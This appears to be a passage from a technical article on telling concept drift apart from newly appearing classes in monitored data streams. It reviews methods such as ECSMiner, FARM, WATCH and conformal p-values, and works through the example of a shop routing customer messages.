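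In tests with decision trees on three streams that contained new classes, ECSMiner missed at most 1.0% of the inputs from those classes and mistook at most 3.0% of the other inputs for new ones. With nearest-neighbour classifiers, it missed up to 8.4%. Masud and colleagues also checked that drift alone doesn't trigger a discovery, using a stream with two classes and a moving boundary between them. ECSMiner declared no inputs new. But the inputs in this stream always came from the same uniform distribution and only the boundary moved, so the drift produced no unusual inputs for ECSMiner to detect.

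A better test was a stream of 20 classes whose averages shifted steadily while classes appeared and disappeared. ECSMiner missed none of the inputs from new classes and declared only 0.02% of those from known classes new. However, it received each input's true label 1,000 inputs later and regularly replaced old classifiers with newly trained ones. Replacing them filters out drift, because an input that has drifted may be an outlier for old classifiers but not for a recent one. At 80 labels a day, the shop would need 25 days to label the 2,000 messages for a single new classifier.

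*Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* tests ECSMiner without these updates, on synthetic streams with new classes but no drift. With five new classes, ECSMiner classified 27% to 34% of the inputs from known classes as new, depending on how well separated the classes were. Masud and colleagues used different data and settings, so the updates may not explain the whole difference, but their low error rates are a poor guide to ECSMiner's performance without labels.

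ECSMiner can also confuse a returning class with a new one, because it counts a class as new if none of its six current classifiers has learned it. A seasonal topic that has been absent for long enough therefore counts as new when it returns, even if the shop labelled hundreds of examples of it a year ago. If two new topics arrive together, ECSMiner reports them as a single group until labels arrive.

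### Extending a known class or declaring a new one

A tight group of outliers could also be a known class in a new form. *MINAS* (de Faria, de Leon Ferreira Carvalho and Gama, 2016) presents a method that explicitly distinguishes a new class from a changed known one. The method represents the known classes as many small clusters, sets aside the inputs that fit none of them, and looks for groups among those inputs. It ignores isolated outliers and treats only a cohesive, representative group as a new pattern, which may be a new concept or an extension of a known one.

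According to *DenDrift* (2021), MINAS measures the distance from the centre of the new group to the centre of the nearest known cluster. It treats the group as an extension of the known class if the distance is below a threshold, and as a novelty otherwise. OLINDDA, an older method, uses the distance to the centre of all the known data instead.

The rule works if drift moves classes only a short way and new classes appear far from the old ones. In the earlier example with two features, billing messages cluster around (2, 0). Suppose the shop finds a tight group of flagged messages around (2, 4), at a distance of 4. With a threshold of 3, MINAS declares a new class, and with a threshold of 5, it treats the group as an extension of billing. The group may be questions about the recall or billing messages from customers using a redesigned form. The distance is the same either way, so no threshold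 gives the right answer in both cases.

Drifted samples can also be added to the wrong class. In the FARM experiment, 1,277 samples from known families had drifted far enough that they were flagged. The nearest known family was correct for 690 of them (54%), but for only a third of those from the upatre family. Extending classes automatically could therefore teach the classifier wrong labels even when the change was correctly identified as drift.

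If the flagged messages don't form a group, that is some evidence for drift. A small shift in all the scores pushes messages over the edges of every known class, so the flagged ones are scattered around those classes. According to *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), methods based on clustering fail when drift doesn't create a new cluster or reach a new region. But a new class can also lack a common theme. Spam about hundreds of different products would be new to the shop, but might never form a group of 50 similar messages.

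A change in the clusters doesn't point to one kind of change either. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* describes a detector that clusters each batch of Android apps and treats a change in the clusters' silhouette coefficient as a sign of drift. This coefficient measures cohesion and separation, and ECSMiner's score is a version of it.

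### Learning better distances

All these rules depend on the features. *Adaptive Image Stream Classification via Convolutional Neural Network with Intrinsic Similarity Metrics* (2018) gives the example of handwritten digits, where a new class of sevens may not be separate enough from a known class of ones when measured on the raw images. The remedy is to train a network that maps the inputs to new features, in which examples of the same class lie close together and different classes lie far apart.

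CADE, the method of Yang, Guo and colleagues, does this with an autoencoder trained on pairs of examples to place those from the same class close together and those from different classes far apart. It then flags an input if its distance from every class centre is large compared with the usual distances within that class. Alharbi and Syed note that CADE also explains why a flagged input is new. But distance from the known classes measures strangeness, as a nonconformity score does, so a heavily altered member of a known class can get the same flag as a member of a new one.

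FARM, short for Few-shot Adaptive Recognition of Malware, uses triplets instead of pairs. Each triplet has an anchor, a positive example from the same family and a negative one from another family. If D is the squared distance between two examples after the mapping, training minimises

max(0, D(anchor, positive) − D(anchor, negative) + α),

together with the error in rebuilding the inputs. The loss is zero once the negative example is farther from the anchor than the positive one by at least the margin α. FARM then divides each known family into dense clusters, because one family may contain several variants, and sets a cut-off distance for each cluster. It flags samples beyond the cut-off of the nearest cluster and collects them in a buffer. When at least ten of them form a dense cluster, its centre becomes a prototype, and later samples near that centre get the prototype's label.

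Guldemir and colleagues trained FARM on eight families and tested it on 4,000 later samples of those families and 4,000 samples from eight others. It flagged 32% of the evolved samples and 84% of the unseen ones. FARM was therefore 2.6 times as likely to flag a sample from a new family as one from an evolved family, so a flag is useful but far from decisive evidence of a new family. If one changed sample in ten came from a new family and the rest from evolved ones, only 23% of the flags would be on new families.

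If a cluster contains evolved members of an existing family, FARM adds a prototype to that family. Otherwise, it creates a new class. Guldemir and colleagues knew which case applied in their experiments because they had the labels and tested evolved and unseen families separately. The clustering finds a group worth labelling, but someone still has to determine whether its samples belong to an existing family or a new one.

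A new class can go mostly undetected. FARM flagged only 20% of samples from the malware family vobfus and accepted the rest as members of known families. Guldemir and colleagues attribute this to vobfus often installing other malware, including fareit and zbot, which were both in the training data. When they retrained the network without one of these two families, the vobfus samples moved close to the other. The samples formed a separate cluster only when both families were left out. Yet after retraining with vobfus as its own class, the network recognised 98% of its samples. The original features contained the information needed to distinguish vobfus, but the mapping learned without vobfus mostly discarded it.

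In a comparison that introduced one unseen family at a time, CADE caught 96% of the new samples on average, but only 64% of its flags were correct. FARM averaged 84% on both measures. Their F1 scores were 0.77 for CADE and 0.83 for FARM, which is a small difference because FARM's score had a standard deviation of 0.20 across families. CADE's catch rate varied so little that it must have flagged at least three quarters of the vobfus samples. A shop worried about missing a new topic might prefer CADE, despite its additional false flags.

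### Separate detectors for drift and new classes

*Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* detects drift and recognizes new classes in parallel. It trains an autoencoder on the first chunk of data and makes a copy. It measures how badly each of the two reconstructs every input, but uses them for different purposes and trains them at different times.

The method uses the original to detect drift. For each chunk, it compares 30 randomly chosen errors with 30 from a buffer of 1,000 earlier ones, using a t-test, and repeats this 15 times. If more than 30% of the tests show a significant increase, it raises an alarm, retrains the original on the new chunk and empties the buffer. To detect new classes, it uses the copy. It estimates how common each size of error was in the first chunk and marks an input as new if errors of that size were rare. It updates the copy only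 after someone has confirmed a new class.

In the drift tests, each new class made up 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of a 200-input chunk. With three new classes, the average distance from a real change (either a drift or a new class) to the nearest alarm was 12 chunks when the classes were least separate and 3.5 when they were most separate. The average distance from an alarm to the nearest real change was 7.3 and 4.1 chunks in the same two cases. Even the shortest of these distances is about 700 inputs.

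The copy was tested on a separate set of streams, in which new classes made up 20% of a chunk. In the streams with five new classes, the copy recognised between 42% and 92% of the new inputs, depending on the separation. It also marked 16% to 19% of the known inputs as new. MINAS marked about 3% of the known inputs as new, but recognised 6% of the new ones at the lowest separation and 80% at the highest.

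These streams contained no drift, so the results don't show how often the copy flags drift as a new class, though the design suggests it would do so often. After a drift, the original adapts, but the copy remains fitted to the old data. If the copy reconstructs the drifted inputs badly, the method marks them as new, chunk after chunk, until someone intervenes. The original can make the opposite error if a new class triggers the alarm, because it then trains on a chunk that includes the new class and starts to treat that class as normal.

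### Using several statistics at once

A single score discards most of what distinguishes one strange input from another. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) proves that, for almost any single score, the data can change in different ways without changing the score's distribution. The proof takes inputs that share a score and makes some of them more common and others rarer. For example, the shop could get more messages about lost parcels and fewer about late ones, and if both kinds have the same scores, the p-values remain uniform.

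The DISC method therefore records many statistics for each input. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. DISC adds noise to an image at several levels, has the model restore it, and compares the noisy image with the restored one. It compares individual pixels, local structure, texture, frequency, and perceptual similarity as measured by another network. Changes that mainly affect the pixels produce different statistics from changes to the picture's content, even when the images are about equally unusual overall.

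Jaziri and colleagues tested whether these statistics could separate five kinds of shift for each of two image collections. For CIFAR-10, these were small adversarial changes, mirrored images, images with a fifth of their pixels blacked out, butterflies and handwritten digits. In one test, an algorithm sorted the images into five clusters without labels. In the other, a small network learned from labelled examples of each shift. The table gives the share of images assigned to the right kind:

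| Statistics | CIFAR-10, clustering | CIFAR-10, labelled shifts | ImageNet, clustering | ImageNet, labelled shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary score alone | 49% | 53% | 23% | 23% |
| Ordinary scores combined | 49% | 71% | 23% | 34% |
| Diffusion model, one statistic | 40% | 38% | 33% | 39% |
| DISC | 51% | 71% | 48% | 62% |

Random guessing among five kinds would be right 20% of the time. On ImageNet, DISC was clearly better than the alternatives. On CIFAR-10, a combination of ordinary scores matched DISC when labelled examples were available, so the benefit came from using several statistics rather than from the diffusion model. Without labelled examples, about half of the images in both datasets went into the wrong group.

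Jaziri and colleagues count each data set or type of corruption as a separate kind of shift, so their figures don't directly measure how often DISC confuses drift with a new class. They count it as an error if DISC mistakes a butterfly for a digit, although both are new classes, or a mirrored image for a blacked-out one, although both belong to known classes.

DISC is also hard to apply to an unexpected shift. The more accurate version needs labelled examples of each shift, which the shop can't have for a topic that nobody has seen. The clustering version requires the number of kinds of shift to be set in advance. Extra statistics don't remove the theoretical limit, because the argument about a single score also applies to any fixed list of statistics on which different inputs can agree. If recall messages and restyled billing messages had the same value for every statistic on the list, DISC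 would put them in the same group.

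## Identifying the change with labels

A member of staff who opens a message about the kettle recall sees at once that it belongs to none of the three classes. Finding such a message takes few labels if the shop reads flagged messages instead of random ones. If a share q of the flags come from the new class, then k flags chosen at random all miss it with probability

(1 − q)ᵏ.

When 29% of the flags are about the recall, ten labels miss it with a probability of 0.71¹⁰, or about 3%. To keep the risk of a miss at or below r, the shop needs

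k ≥ ln(r) / ln(1 − q)

labels. The table assumes a threshold of 0.05 and p-values near zero for all recall messages.

| Recall messages a day | Share of flags | Risk that ten labelled flags miss them | Flags to label for a 5% risk | Random messages to label for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29% | 3% | 9 | 149 |
| 10 | 17% | 16% | 17 | 299 |
| 3 | 6% | 56% | 52 | 998 |

The shop flags only 50 to 70 messages a day, so with 80 labels it can read all of them and find even the three recall messages. This advantage disappears if the new class gets ordinary p-values, because the class is then no more common among the flagged messages than in the rest of the traffic. In that case, the last column applies.

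A single odd message may be a stray, so the shop might want to see three before planning a fourth class. With 20 recall messages a day, ten labelled flags include at least three of them 59% of the time, and 20 labelled flags do so 96% of the time. A sample containing only known classes is weaker evidence. If ten labelled flags all belong to known classes, the shop can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a new class that makes up more than 26% of the flags. With 80 such flags, the limit is 3.7%.

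Flagged messages are a poor sample for measuring accuracy, because the shop selected them for being strange. The shop should therefore use some of its labels on random messages, for example 60 of the 80. The random messages also help distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in their correct labels.

### Allowing for a change in the inputs

WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, makes this distinction with weighted conformal p-values. Suppose the share of messages from phones rises from 20% to 60%, while the messages from each device look the same as before. Phone messages are now 0.6/0.2 = 3 times as common as in the reference set, and laptop messages are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times as common. WATCH uses this ratio as the weight wᵢ of each reference message. For a new message with score s and weight w, and a random number u between 0 and 1, the p-value without ties is

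p = (sum of wᵢ over reference scores > s + u × w) / (sum of all wᵢ + w).

This p-value has the same form as the localized one, but its weights correct for a change in the traffic as a whole rather than depend on how close each reference message is to the new one.

Suppose 60 of the 200 phone messages and 40 of the 800 laptop messages in the reference set have higher scores than a new phone message. The new message's ordinary p-value is about 100/1001, or 0.10. Its weighted p-value is about (60 × 3 + 40 × 0.5)/1003, or 0.20, because high scores are more common on phones and the shop now gets more phone messages. If the weights are correct and the right label for each input hasn't changed, weighted p-values are uniform, so the switch to phones doesn't cause an alarm.

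The shop doesn't know the true ratios, so WATCH estimates them by training a classifier to tell recent inputs from reference inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and assigns three-to-one odds that a certain kind of message is recent, the estimated ratio for that kind is 3.

Reweighting makes the reference set less informative. Pournaderi (2026) shows in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* that the error caused by a limited reference set depends on the average squared weight, K². With the weights above, K² is 0.2 × 3² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 2, so 1,000 weighted messages are as informative as roughly 500 ordinary ones. If phones had made up only 1% of the reference set, K² would be about 36, and the 1,000 messages would be as informative as about 28. No finite weight can make up for inputs that never occur in the reference data.

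### Reading a pair of alarms

WATCH runs two test martingales side by side. The first uses only the inputs and scores each one by its distance to the nearest earlier examples. The second uses inputs with their true labels and, for a classifier, scores each example as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.

The labelled martingale starts with equal weights. When the wealth of the input martingale passes a set threshold, WATCH starts to estimate the weights and stops adding new messages to the reference set. From then on, the labelled martingale bets against two assumptions at once, that the right label for each input is the same as before and that the estimated weights are correct. Prinster and colleagues read the pair as follows:

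| Input martingale | Labelled martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, to which WATCH has adapted |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift, with inputs outside the known range |
| No change detected | Alarm | Concept shift |

A test of WATCH's adaptation on US medical spending data made younger and better-educated patients more common after the 500th of 3,000 cases. These patients' spending was easier to predict, but an ordinary martingale still raised alarms. WATCH narrowed its prediction intervals and raised none.

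Adaptation has to fail when the shift is too large. On small photographs, WATCH tolerated a slight change in brightness when more than half of the images remained clean, but raised an alarm when the change was severe and only 30% were clean. Across several kinds of image corruption, it raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary martingale. Under the most severe corruption, it reacted sooner, after an average of 130 images rather than 170.

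To simulate concept shift, Prinster and colleagues altered the labels in three tabular datasets. WATCH detected the changes after an average of 116, 190 and 173 labelled cases. A method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model* that tests the rate of prediction errors directly took 537, 603 and 803 cases. Ordinary martingales that used the labels were as fast as WATCH, so its weights add tolerance and a diagnosis without speeding up detection. At 80 labels a day, the shop would wait about one and a half to two and a half days for WATCH to detect a change.

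The diagnosis itself has had less testing. On the medical data, the two martingales followed the expected patterns for a mild covariate shift, an extreme covariate shift and a concept shift. But these paths were averages over 200 runs, so they don't show how often a single run would lead to the wrong diagnosis.

Whether WATCH treats a shift as extreme also depends on how well it can estimate the weights. In a simulation where no straight boundary separated old inputs from new ones, logistic regression estimated the weights badly and WATCH raised an alarm. With a neural network, WATCH adapted to the same shift without raising an alarm. An alarm may therefore mean only that the shop chose too simple an estimator. Pournaderi notes that a small labelled sample from current traffic can also test the assumptions. But this test can't prove either assumption, or show which one is wrong when it finds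 a mismatch.

Once WATCH has fixed the reference set, its limit on false alarms is only approximate, as with other fixed sets. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is then guaranteed only if the reference scores match their true distribution exactly.

### Where a new class would land in WATCH

Prinster and colleagues don't discuss new classes, so this is an inference from their formulas. Suppose recall messages look unlike all earlier ones and make up a large share of the traffic. The input martingale detects them, and WATCH starts to estimate weights. The reference set contains no such messages, so their estimated weight w may become very large. p then approaches u, a random number, so the strangest messages would look ordinary.

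WATCH has a safeguard against this. If the new message's own weight exceeds a set share of the total, such as 10%, conformal prediction could no longer exclude any label, so WATCH drops the term u × w. The classifier gives no probability to a label it doesn't have, so a recall message gets the maximum score of 1. No reference score exceeds it, and p is 0. The labelled martingale therefore also raises an alarm, and WATCH diagnoses extreme covariate shift. The factory's new camera could get the same diagnosis, although it brought no new kind of part.

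Other new classes would match different entries in the table. If recall messages closely resembled returns messages but needed a different label, the inputs would hardly change, so only the labelled martingale would raise an alarm and WATCH would report concept shift. Prinster and colleagues give a related medical example in which a new microbe makes sepsis more likely in children. If age is the only input, the inputs look the same as before, so the change counts as concept shift.

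A small topic could even pass as harmless for a while. If it makes up 2% of the traffic, a bet on the average p-value needs about 5,000 messages to detect it. The input martingale gets that many in five days, but the labelled martingale needs two months at 80 labels a day. In the weeks between, the pair would indicate a mild covariate shift. So a new class can lead to any of the three diagnoses, depending on its share of the traffic and how closely it resembles known classes. The shop should check the labels for "none of the three", which WATCH doesn't do.

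### Measuring inputs and labelling on separate axes

*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) measures how much of a change lies in the inputs and how much in their labelling, instead of reading two alarms. The method pools equal numbers of old and new labelled examples and trains two classifiers to predict which period each example comes from. One is given only the input, and the other is given the input and its label. If adding the label improves the predictions, the labelling has changed.

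The measure of success is the log loss on held-out examples, which is ln 2 = 0.693 for pure guessing and 0 for certain, correct answers. The two axes are

input axis = ln 2 − loss from the input alone

labelling axis = loss from the input alone − loss from the input and label.

The axes add up to the total information that an example carries about its period. Oda proves that the labelling axis is exactly zero under pure covariate shift, however large the shift is. If the inputs have not changed and each has one correct label in each period, the labelling axis divided by ln 2 equals the share of inputs whose correct label has changed.

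For the shop, ideal classifiers would give these values:

| Change | Loss from message alone | Loss from message and label | Input axis | Labelling axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Phones rise from 20% to 60% | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Refund questions, 10% of messages, move from billing to returns | 0.693 | 0.624 | 0 | 0.069 |
| New topic with 10% of messages, unlike all known ones | 0.657 | 0.657 | 0.036 | 0 |
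| New topic with 10% of messages, worded like known ones | 0.693 | 0.657 | 0 | 0.036 |

In the third row, the date of every refund question can be inferred from its label, so the loss falls by a tenth. The last two rows follow from the definitions in Oda's paper, though the paper doesn't include them, and assume that the staff label the new topic "other". The total is 0.036 in both rows, and the axis it appears on depends only on how closely the new topic resembles known messages. A new class therefore has no fixed place on these axes, just as it has none in WATCH.

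Errors in real classifiers can distort the labelling axis. Oda proves that it can be too high by at most the avoidable loss of the classifier that sees only inputs, and too low by at most the avoidable loss of the other classifier. In tests on 202 pairs of datasets, the labelling axis separated every concept shift from every covariate shift. A nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity did as well on these data, but in a separate simulation it became unreliable at 64 features, while the two classifiers still worked at 256.

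#### Results on data streams

*What Changed?* uses the two axes to build a monitor with three possible results. The monitor reports real drift if the labelling axis rises, and virtual drift if only the input axis rises. If old and new inputs barely overlap, it reports that the two periods are incomparable. The labelling axis cannot exceed ln 2 minus the input axis, so in this case it is low whether or not the labelling has changed.

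Real changes can affect both the inputs and the labelling, as in the INSECTS stream, where the temperature cycles. At each of the five recorded changes, the input axis was between 0.26 and 0.31 and the labelling axis between 0.13 and 0.24. Between the three segments with similar conditions, the labelling axis never exceeded 0.03. The monitor thus detected the return of an earlier state, and a classifier trained on that state might be worth restoring.

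In tests on 40 simulated streams of 20,000 inputs, the monitor raised no false alarms, missed no changes and named every type of change correctly, but it took 500 to 1,650 inputs to do so. Ten streams had no change, ten had a pure covariate shift, and the other 20, from the standard generators SEA and STAGGER, had a change in the labelling rule.

Oda's reimplementation of WATCH was much faster on sharp changes, needing 34 to 51 inputs on STAGGER and identifying covariate shifts within 55 to 103. On SEA, where the change is weaker, it missed three of five changes and took 821 and 5,506 inputs to detect the other two. It also raised false alarms on two of five unchanged streams at every threshold tried. These results come from Oda, who proposed the competing method, and the benchmark does not reward adapting to mild shifts, which is WATCH's main purpose.

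Both methods had a label for every input. With 80 labels a day, WATCH's best delays would last less than a day at the shop, and the two-axis monitor's would last one to three weeks. When the labels arrived 1,000 inputs late, the two-axis monitor detected real drift 1,000 inputs later but virtual drift no later than before.

#### New classes on the labelling axis

Oda (2026) tested the method on new classes in *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task*. With five known classes of photographs, some batches contained altered versions of known images, with different brightness, for example, and in other batches half of the images came from new classes. Three common label-free scores flagged both kinds of batch as unusual but barely distinguished between them. They ranked a batch with new classes above an altered one 50% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The labelling axis did so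 99% of the time. With 50 known classes and a stronger network, the label-free scores did so 65% to 68% of the time and the labelling axis 98%.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the labels already marked every image from a new class as "other", so anyone with those labels could count such images without two more classifiers. The method is more useful when known inputs get a different known label, as the refund questions do, because no single label then looks odd.

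The shop can't save work by using the classifier's own predictions in place of labels. A prediction depends only on the input, so it gives the second classifier no information beyond the input itself.

The verdicts in the table can mislead when a new topic is unlike all known messages. Only the input axis rises, so the monitor would report virtual drift. The recommended response to virtual drift is to keep the classifier, which would go on sending every recall message to the wrong team.

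### Has this label occurred before?

In all of these methods, a person recognises the new class. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, instead test whether the next label will be one that the labelled data don't contain. Their conformal Good-Turing p-value needs only the labels seen so far. If M₁ labels have occurred exactly once among n examples, then

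p = (M₁ + 1) / (n + 1).

Suppose the staff note a detailed topic for each of nine messages: four about late parcels, three about wrong sizes, one about a double charge and one about a lost voucher. Two topics have occurred only once, so p = (2 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.3. If the tenth message has a new topic, three of the ten will have a topic that occurs only once. Under exchangeability, each of the ten is equally likely to have come last, so the last one has a unique topic with probability 3/10. The name comes from Good and Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting a new species from the number of species seen once.

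The null hypothesis is that the label is new, so a small p-value is evidence that the label has occurred before. Xie and colleagues prove that, for any threshold t, the probability that the label is new and the p-value is at most t is no greater than t. They also prove that no other valid p-value based only on how often each label has occurred can be lower, unless it uses random numbers.

A second version also uses the inputs, counting only the once-seen examples that resemble the common labels at least as much as the new input does. Suppose the shop's 1,000 reference messages include 12 whose topics occur only once. A message more typical of the common topics than all 12 gets p = 1/1001, and a message less typical than all of them gets 13/1001, or about 0.013. A test at the 5% level would therefore reject "new topic" for every message. The guarantee still holds because new topics should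 be rarer than 5% if nothing changes.

Evidence for a new label comes from a separate test of the hypothesis that the label has occurred before. Xie and colleagues combine both tests with ordinary conformal prediction to produce a set of possible labels, which can include a "joker" that stands for all labels not yet seen. With a probability the user chooses, such as 90%, the set contains the true label, or the joker if the label is new. Ordinary conformal prediction gives no such guarantee. In one of their examples, half of the next labels are new, so ordinary sets can contain the true label at most half the time, whatever probability the user chooses. On photographs of 2,000 celebrities, where the next face often belonged to someone not yet in the data, the sets with jokers reached their target of 80%.

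The method assumes exchangeability, so it covers only rare labels that were always part of the traffic but happened not to occur in the sample. The kettle recall didn't exist when the staff labelled the reference messages. With only three classes, all large, no label has occurred exactly once, so p is 1/1001 for every message, and the method almost rules out a new class on the morning the recall begins. The test for evidence of a new label doesn't help either, because its p-value is always above 1 with three classes this large and the default settings.

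The number of topics seen only once is still a useful baseline. With 12 such topics among 1,000 messages, about 1.2% of new messages should be on topics missing from the reference set, even if nothing has changed. That is about one message in a random sample of 80. Five or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so if the staff find that many, new topics are probably arriving faster than before.

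### Choosing a response

The labels of flagged and random messages together suggest what to do:

| What the labels show | Likely change | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Known labels, and the classifier is right about as often as before | Harmless covariate shift | Keep the classifier and reweight or replace the reference set |
| Known labels in new proportions, with the same error rate in each class | Label shift | Adjust the classifier's probabilities to the new proportions |
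| Familiar messages that now need a different known label | Concept shift | Retrain on recent labels and correct or drop the old ones |
| Known labels, but unfamiliar messages and many errors | Inputs outside the known range | Repair a faulty source, or label examples of the new kind and retrain |
| Several messages on one subject that fit no known label | Novel class | Send such messages to staff, collect examples and add a class |

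Flags also speed up collecting examples of a new class. The shop finds all 20 recall messages a day by reading every flag, so it has 100 examples after five days. If it instead labeled 80 random messages a day, it would find fewer than two recall messages a day and need about two months to collect 100.

*What Changed?* measures the benefit of a correct diagnosis in simulated streams that contain no new classes. Retraining required 2,000 labels, or 25 days of the shop's labeling budget. After a covariate shift, retraining raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%, so the policy that acted on the diagnosis kept the classifier and saved the labels. After the STAGGER changes, the same policy retrained, and accuracy over the stream was 86.2%, compared with 60.4% without retraining.

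#### Acting on a belief

The shop may have to act before the evidence is conclusive. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller, Drift2Act, that assigns a probability to each of four states: no drift, covariate drift, concept drift and drift in a subgroup. It updates these probabilities from changes in the network's internal features, the classifier's uncertainty and, when labels arrive, the classifier's calibration. It then weighs the expected benefit of each action against its cost. A label costs 0.05 units, a rollback 1.5 and retraining 12, so retraining costs as much as 240 labels.

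None of the four states represents a new class, but the shop could add one that does. Suppose it considers drift 70% likely and a new class 30% likely, and expects 29% of the flags to be about the new topic if there is one. Suppose also that the staff wrongly answer "none of the three" for 1% of flags from known classes. If they label ten flags and give this answer for three, the probability of a new class rises from 30% to 99.9%. If they give it for none of the ten, the probability falls to 1.4%.

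Drift2Act supplements its belief with labels for a random sample of recent inputs. It uses these labels to calculate an upper limit for the current error rate, which holds at all times with a chosen probability. While this limit stays below a tolerance, the controller chooses among actions that use few resources, such as recalibrating the classifier or requesting more labels. Otherwise, it hands inputs to people and schedules a rollback or retraining.

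Lamaakal and colleagues tested this on three image streams with a tolerance of 20%. The controller had 0, 1 and 0 safety violations, compared with 46, 63 and 52 for a system that raised alarms but took no action. Without the error limit, the controller had 7, 11 and 8 violations, and its cost was about three quarters as high. So most of the improvement came from acting on the belief, and the random labels removed nearly all of the remaining violations.

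Such a limit can miss a small new class. With 80 random labels and a standard bound for a single check, the upper limit is about 14 percentage points above the observed error rate, so the shop could find up to five errors in the sample and still be within a 20% tolerance. If messages about a recall make up 2% of the traffic, they add at most two points to the error rate, even if the classifier gets all of them wrong. The shop therefore needs a separate rule for new classes, such as starting to collect examples once three flagged messages on the same subject fit none of the labels.

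## What p-values cannot reveal

A better score or a larger reference set would solve many of the problems described so far. But some changes would go undetected with any score or threshold, because the data the shop monitors don't contain the difference it is looking for.

### When only the right labels change

Suppose refund questions make up 10% of the messages, and the shop moves refunds from the billing team to the returns team. Customers keep writing the same messages, and the classifier still sends refund questions to billing. Accuracy falls from 97.1% to about 87%, but the distribution of the p-values stays the same.

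The shop uses the messages, a fixed classifier and a fixed reference set to calculate credibility, distances between messages and the size of each predicted class. If the messages have the same distribution as before, so does everything the shop calculates from them. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm therefore has a 5% chance of detecting the shift, and collecting more messages doesn't raise that chance.

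Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested this on TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data. TabPFN was trained on millions of artificial datasets and classifies new rows after reading some labelled examples, without further training. Their monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its predictions on a batch of unlabelled rows while staying right on a set of labelled rows. This is easier if the batch looks unlike the labelled rows, so a low error on the labelled rows after retraining is a sign of change. CALD ranks this error against the errors from unchanged batches, much as one would compute a conformal p-value.

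Exchanging the class labels without changing the inputs, to simulate concept shift, lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points on the ten datasets. Detection was measured as the probability that CALD ranks a changed batch as stranger than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. On nine datasets, this probability stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. On the tenth, Covertype, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but only because the sampling method used the labels, so exchanging them also caused a slight change in the batch's inputs, which CALD detected.

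Changing the class proportions instead barely affected accuracy, yet detection reached 0.92 or more on seven datasets. CALD thus detected this mild change but missed the concept shift that ruined the predictions. The argument above already implies the result for concept shift, so the experiment mainly checks that no label information leaked into the monitor, which can easily happen, as Covertype shows.

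Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, found the same with 1.37 million loans from 11 years. Altering only the outcomes left four label-free statistics exactly unchanged in every period. Altering the inputs raised the population stability index of the features by up to 1.84, and the usual alarm threshold is 0.2. Outcomes in consumer credit can take 12 to 36 months to arrive, so a lender might not notice a pure concept shift for years.

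### Uniform p-values despite labels

Labels make a concept shift detectable in principle, but the p-values can stay uniform after the shift even when the score uses labels. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructs such a case with pairs of numbers in *Conformal Blindness*.

Suppose the shop predicts how long its staff need to answer a message, y, from the length of the message, x. It measures both in standard deviations from their old averages, and they follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. For a message of length x, the answering time then has mean x/2 and variance 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Hallberg Szabadváry scores each pair by the probability density of y given x, which is the ideal score for narrow predictions. It ranks the pairs in the same order as the distance between the actual time and the predicted one,

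|y − x/2|.

If the averages of x and y change but their spread and correlation don't, the scores change only if the average of y − x/2 does. With a large reference set from before the change, this gives:

| New averages of x and y | Average of y − x/2 | Share of p-values at or below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (no change) | 0 | 5% |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 21% |
| 20 and 10 | 0 | 5% |

In a simulation with 10,000 pairs before the change and 10,000 after it, a test martingale's wealth exceeded 10²⁵⁵ when the averages moved to 2 and 2. When they moved to 20 and 10, its wealth kept falling, although the old and new pairs formed two separate clusters. No other bet could have done better, because the p-values were uniform.

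This undetected change does not make the predictions less accurate, because extra length still adds the same amount of time to answering a message. But a shop might still want to know that its messages have suddenly become much longer.

Harmful changes can go undetected in the same way. Suppose the shop gets 50 refund questions and 50 voucher questions a day, and the classifier gives each one a probability of 0.9 for billing. Refunds belong to billing and vouchers to returns, so the classifier is right about the refunds and wrong about the vouchers. Then the two teams swap these tasks. The messages stay the same, and the score that WATCH uses for labelled data, 1 minus the probability of the true label, is still 0.1 for 50 of them and 0.9 for the other 50. The p-values therefore stay uniform, even if the shop ranks each message within its true class. Accuracy also stays the same, but the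 50 customers a day with refund questions no longer reach the right team. Oda's labelling axis would register the swap because it uses each message together with its label.

One remedy is to add a second score, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a pair lies from the old average, allowing for spread and correlation. The shift to 20 and 10 has a size of 20 by this measure, and Hallberg Szabadváry detected it by blending the distance with the original score. In theory, the most powerful score is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a pair is after the change with how probable it was before. For this shift, the ratio depends only on x, so the shop would do best to monitor message length alone, but the shop would have to know in advance what kind of change to expect.

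The Mahalanobis distance also misses some changes, because it ignores direction. If all messages of below-average length disappeared, the distances would have the same distribution as before, since the old messages were distributed symmetrically about their centre.

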